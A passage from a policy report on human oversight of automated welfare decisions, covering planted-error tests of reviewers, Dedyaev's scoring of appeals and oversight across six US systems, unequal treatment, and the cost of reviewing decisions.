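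The best evidence for such searches comes from Michigan, where a review of automated fraud findings reached people who had never appealed. The software should not also make the corrections unsupervised, given the risk of duplicate adjustments in Ontario. An agency should automate the search but check for earlier corrections before it changes any payments.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

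An agency might adopt all of these measures and still miss most errors. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but provide little of it. The most direct way for an agency to test its own review is to give staff files with known errors and count how many they catch.

Suppose an agency mixes 200 such files into ordinary work and removes them before they affect anyone's benefit. Staff catch 120, so the detection rate is 60%. The usual 95% margin of error is:

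1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.068

The true rate is probably between 53% and 67%. With 50 planted errors, the margin would be about 14 points either way. The margin would also be wider than the formula suggests if only a few people reviewed all the files, because the result would depend heavily on who they were.

An override rate cannot provide this information, because it leaves out the errors that staff missed.

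The overall detection rate can also mask differences between types of error. If the agency planted 200 errors, staff might have caught 90 of 100 mistyped wages but only 30 of 100 misapplied rules. Training or a better display would probably help staff catch misapplied rules more than extra time would. The agency should also count how many errors staff actually corrected. If the software rejected 30 of their 120 corrections, only 90 of the 200 planted errors, or 45%, would have ended in the right result.

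The errors in the planted files need to resemble real mistakes. The test should also include files known to be correct, because the net gain from overrides depends partly on how many correct results staff overturn. The Los Angeles chatbot trial was similar in that it used deliberately wrong suggestions, but it tested advice rather than an agency's actual review process.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software assurance, proposes repeating tests of this kind over time and comparing the time reviews take with the time reviewers have. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that reviewers should have to give reasons whether they agree or disagree with the machine, and that someone should audit a sample of the agreements. Written reasons for agreeing could easily turn into stock phrases, so the audit is more informative. If auditors find 12 mistakes in 300 accepted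 results, an office that accepts 10,000 a month is letting through about 400 wrong ones.

### Dedyaev's scale for appeals and oversight

Outsiders can compare government systems by their published safeguards, though few can plant errors in the systems. Dedyaev's 2026 study of US welfare systems scores the quality of appeals from 0 to 3 and human oversight from 0 to 2, and also scores four other features.

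| Score | Appeals | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absent or merely formal | Absent or nominal |
| 1 | Available, but the recipient bears the burden and costs | After the algorithm has produced a decision |
| 2 | Effective, with penalties suspended during review | Before the decision, with the system supporting a human decision-maker |
| 3 | Effective, with the state bearing the cost of errors | Not used |

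The scores are meant to reflect practice, including how many decisions change on appeal and how often staff reject a recommendation. Dedyaev applied them to six systems at 14 points in time. Two screen for unemployment fraud, in Michigan and New York. The others are Allegheny County's child protection tool, an Illinois system that assigns people to Medicaid plans, and programmes in Los Angeles County and Washington State aimed at preventing homelessness.

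Michigan's appeal score fell from 1 to 0 as MiDAS came into use. New York's score stayed at 1, but Dedyaev argues that its appeals became less useful, partly because the agency could find fraud without having to prove intent. The Los Angeles and Washington programmes have no appeal score because they offer extra help and take nothing away from people they do not select. If the Los Angeles programme makes a mistake, someone may receive help they did not need.

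In Allegheny County, staff exercised judgement before the decision but there was no effective appeal, so a high score for one safeguard does not guarantee a high score for the other. It was also the only system where published override figures confirmed that staff exercised such judgement. Dedyaev concludes that oversight works better before a decision than after it. This is plausible because people may find it easier to disagree when they have not yet seen an official result, but one confirmed case is weak evidence.

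The study has other limits. Dedyaev coded every case alone and chose the six for their role in a theory about how welfare systems become punitive. Systems that ended up in court also leave more documents than those that changed quietly, and important evidence on Los Angeles was still unpublished. Dedyaev rejects crisis as an alternative explanation partly because the New York and Michigan systems both "emerged from the pandemic crisis" and then diverged, but elsewhere in the study Dedyaev dates Michigan's system, MiDAS, to 2013.

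The oversight scale also poorly measures whether reviewers catch mistakes, because it relies on how often they reject recommendations. A system could score 2 even if its reviewers missed 80% of planted errors. A state that compensates people generously but collects disputed debts during the review does not clearly fit any level of the appeals scale. The scores are most useful for spotting a missing safeguard, such as Allegheny's lack of an appeal.

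### Unequal treatment and cost

When staff have discretion, people in similar situations can get different results. Australia's home-care approvals showed evidence of this. Biased overrides could do more harm than inconsistent ones. An agency can limit the problem by publishing override rates for each office and group, and by planting the same error in files that are identical except for the name. If many caseworkers override a result for the same reason, the agency should change the rule so that everyone benefits.

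Removing discretion does not guarantee equal treatment. Even when applied consistently, Washington's formula could give a person with an unlisted condition fewer hours than someone with a listed condition and the same needs. Granting the first person an exception would make the two people's treatment more equal.

The objection about cost is harder to answer in general. Suppose 72 of the agency's 720 daily decisions are wrong and a 30-minute review corrects three-quarters of the wrong decisions it covers. Reviewing every decision for 30 minutes would correct 54 of them for $18,000. Suppose the five-minute check in the cheaper arrangement sends half of the wrong decisions to full review. That arrangement would correct 27 decisions for $4,800, including the cost of the checks. Reviewing everything therefore corrects another 27 decisions for an extra $13,200, or about $489 each. If a wrong decision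 costs a household $300 a month for six months, or $1,800 in total, the extra review is a good use of public money.

The agency pays for the review, while most of the gain goes to the household. SNAP's new penalties give states a financial reason to review cases, because a state that fails to correct errors may have to pay part of the cost of its benefits. In Chohlas-Wood's simulations, the reviews a state would need to bring its payment error rate below 6% generally cost much less than even the lowest penalty. Finding a family that was wrongly refused doesn't reduce the penalty, so reviews of refusals would need their own funding.
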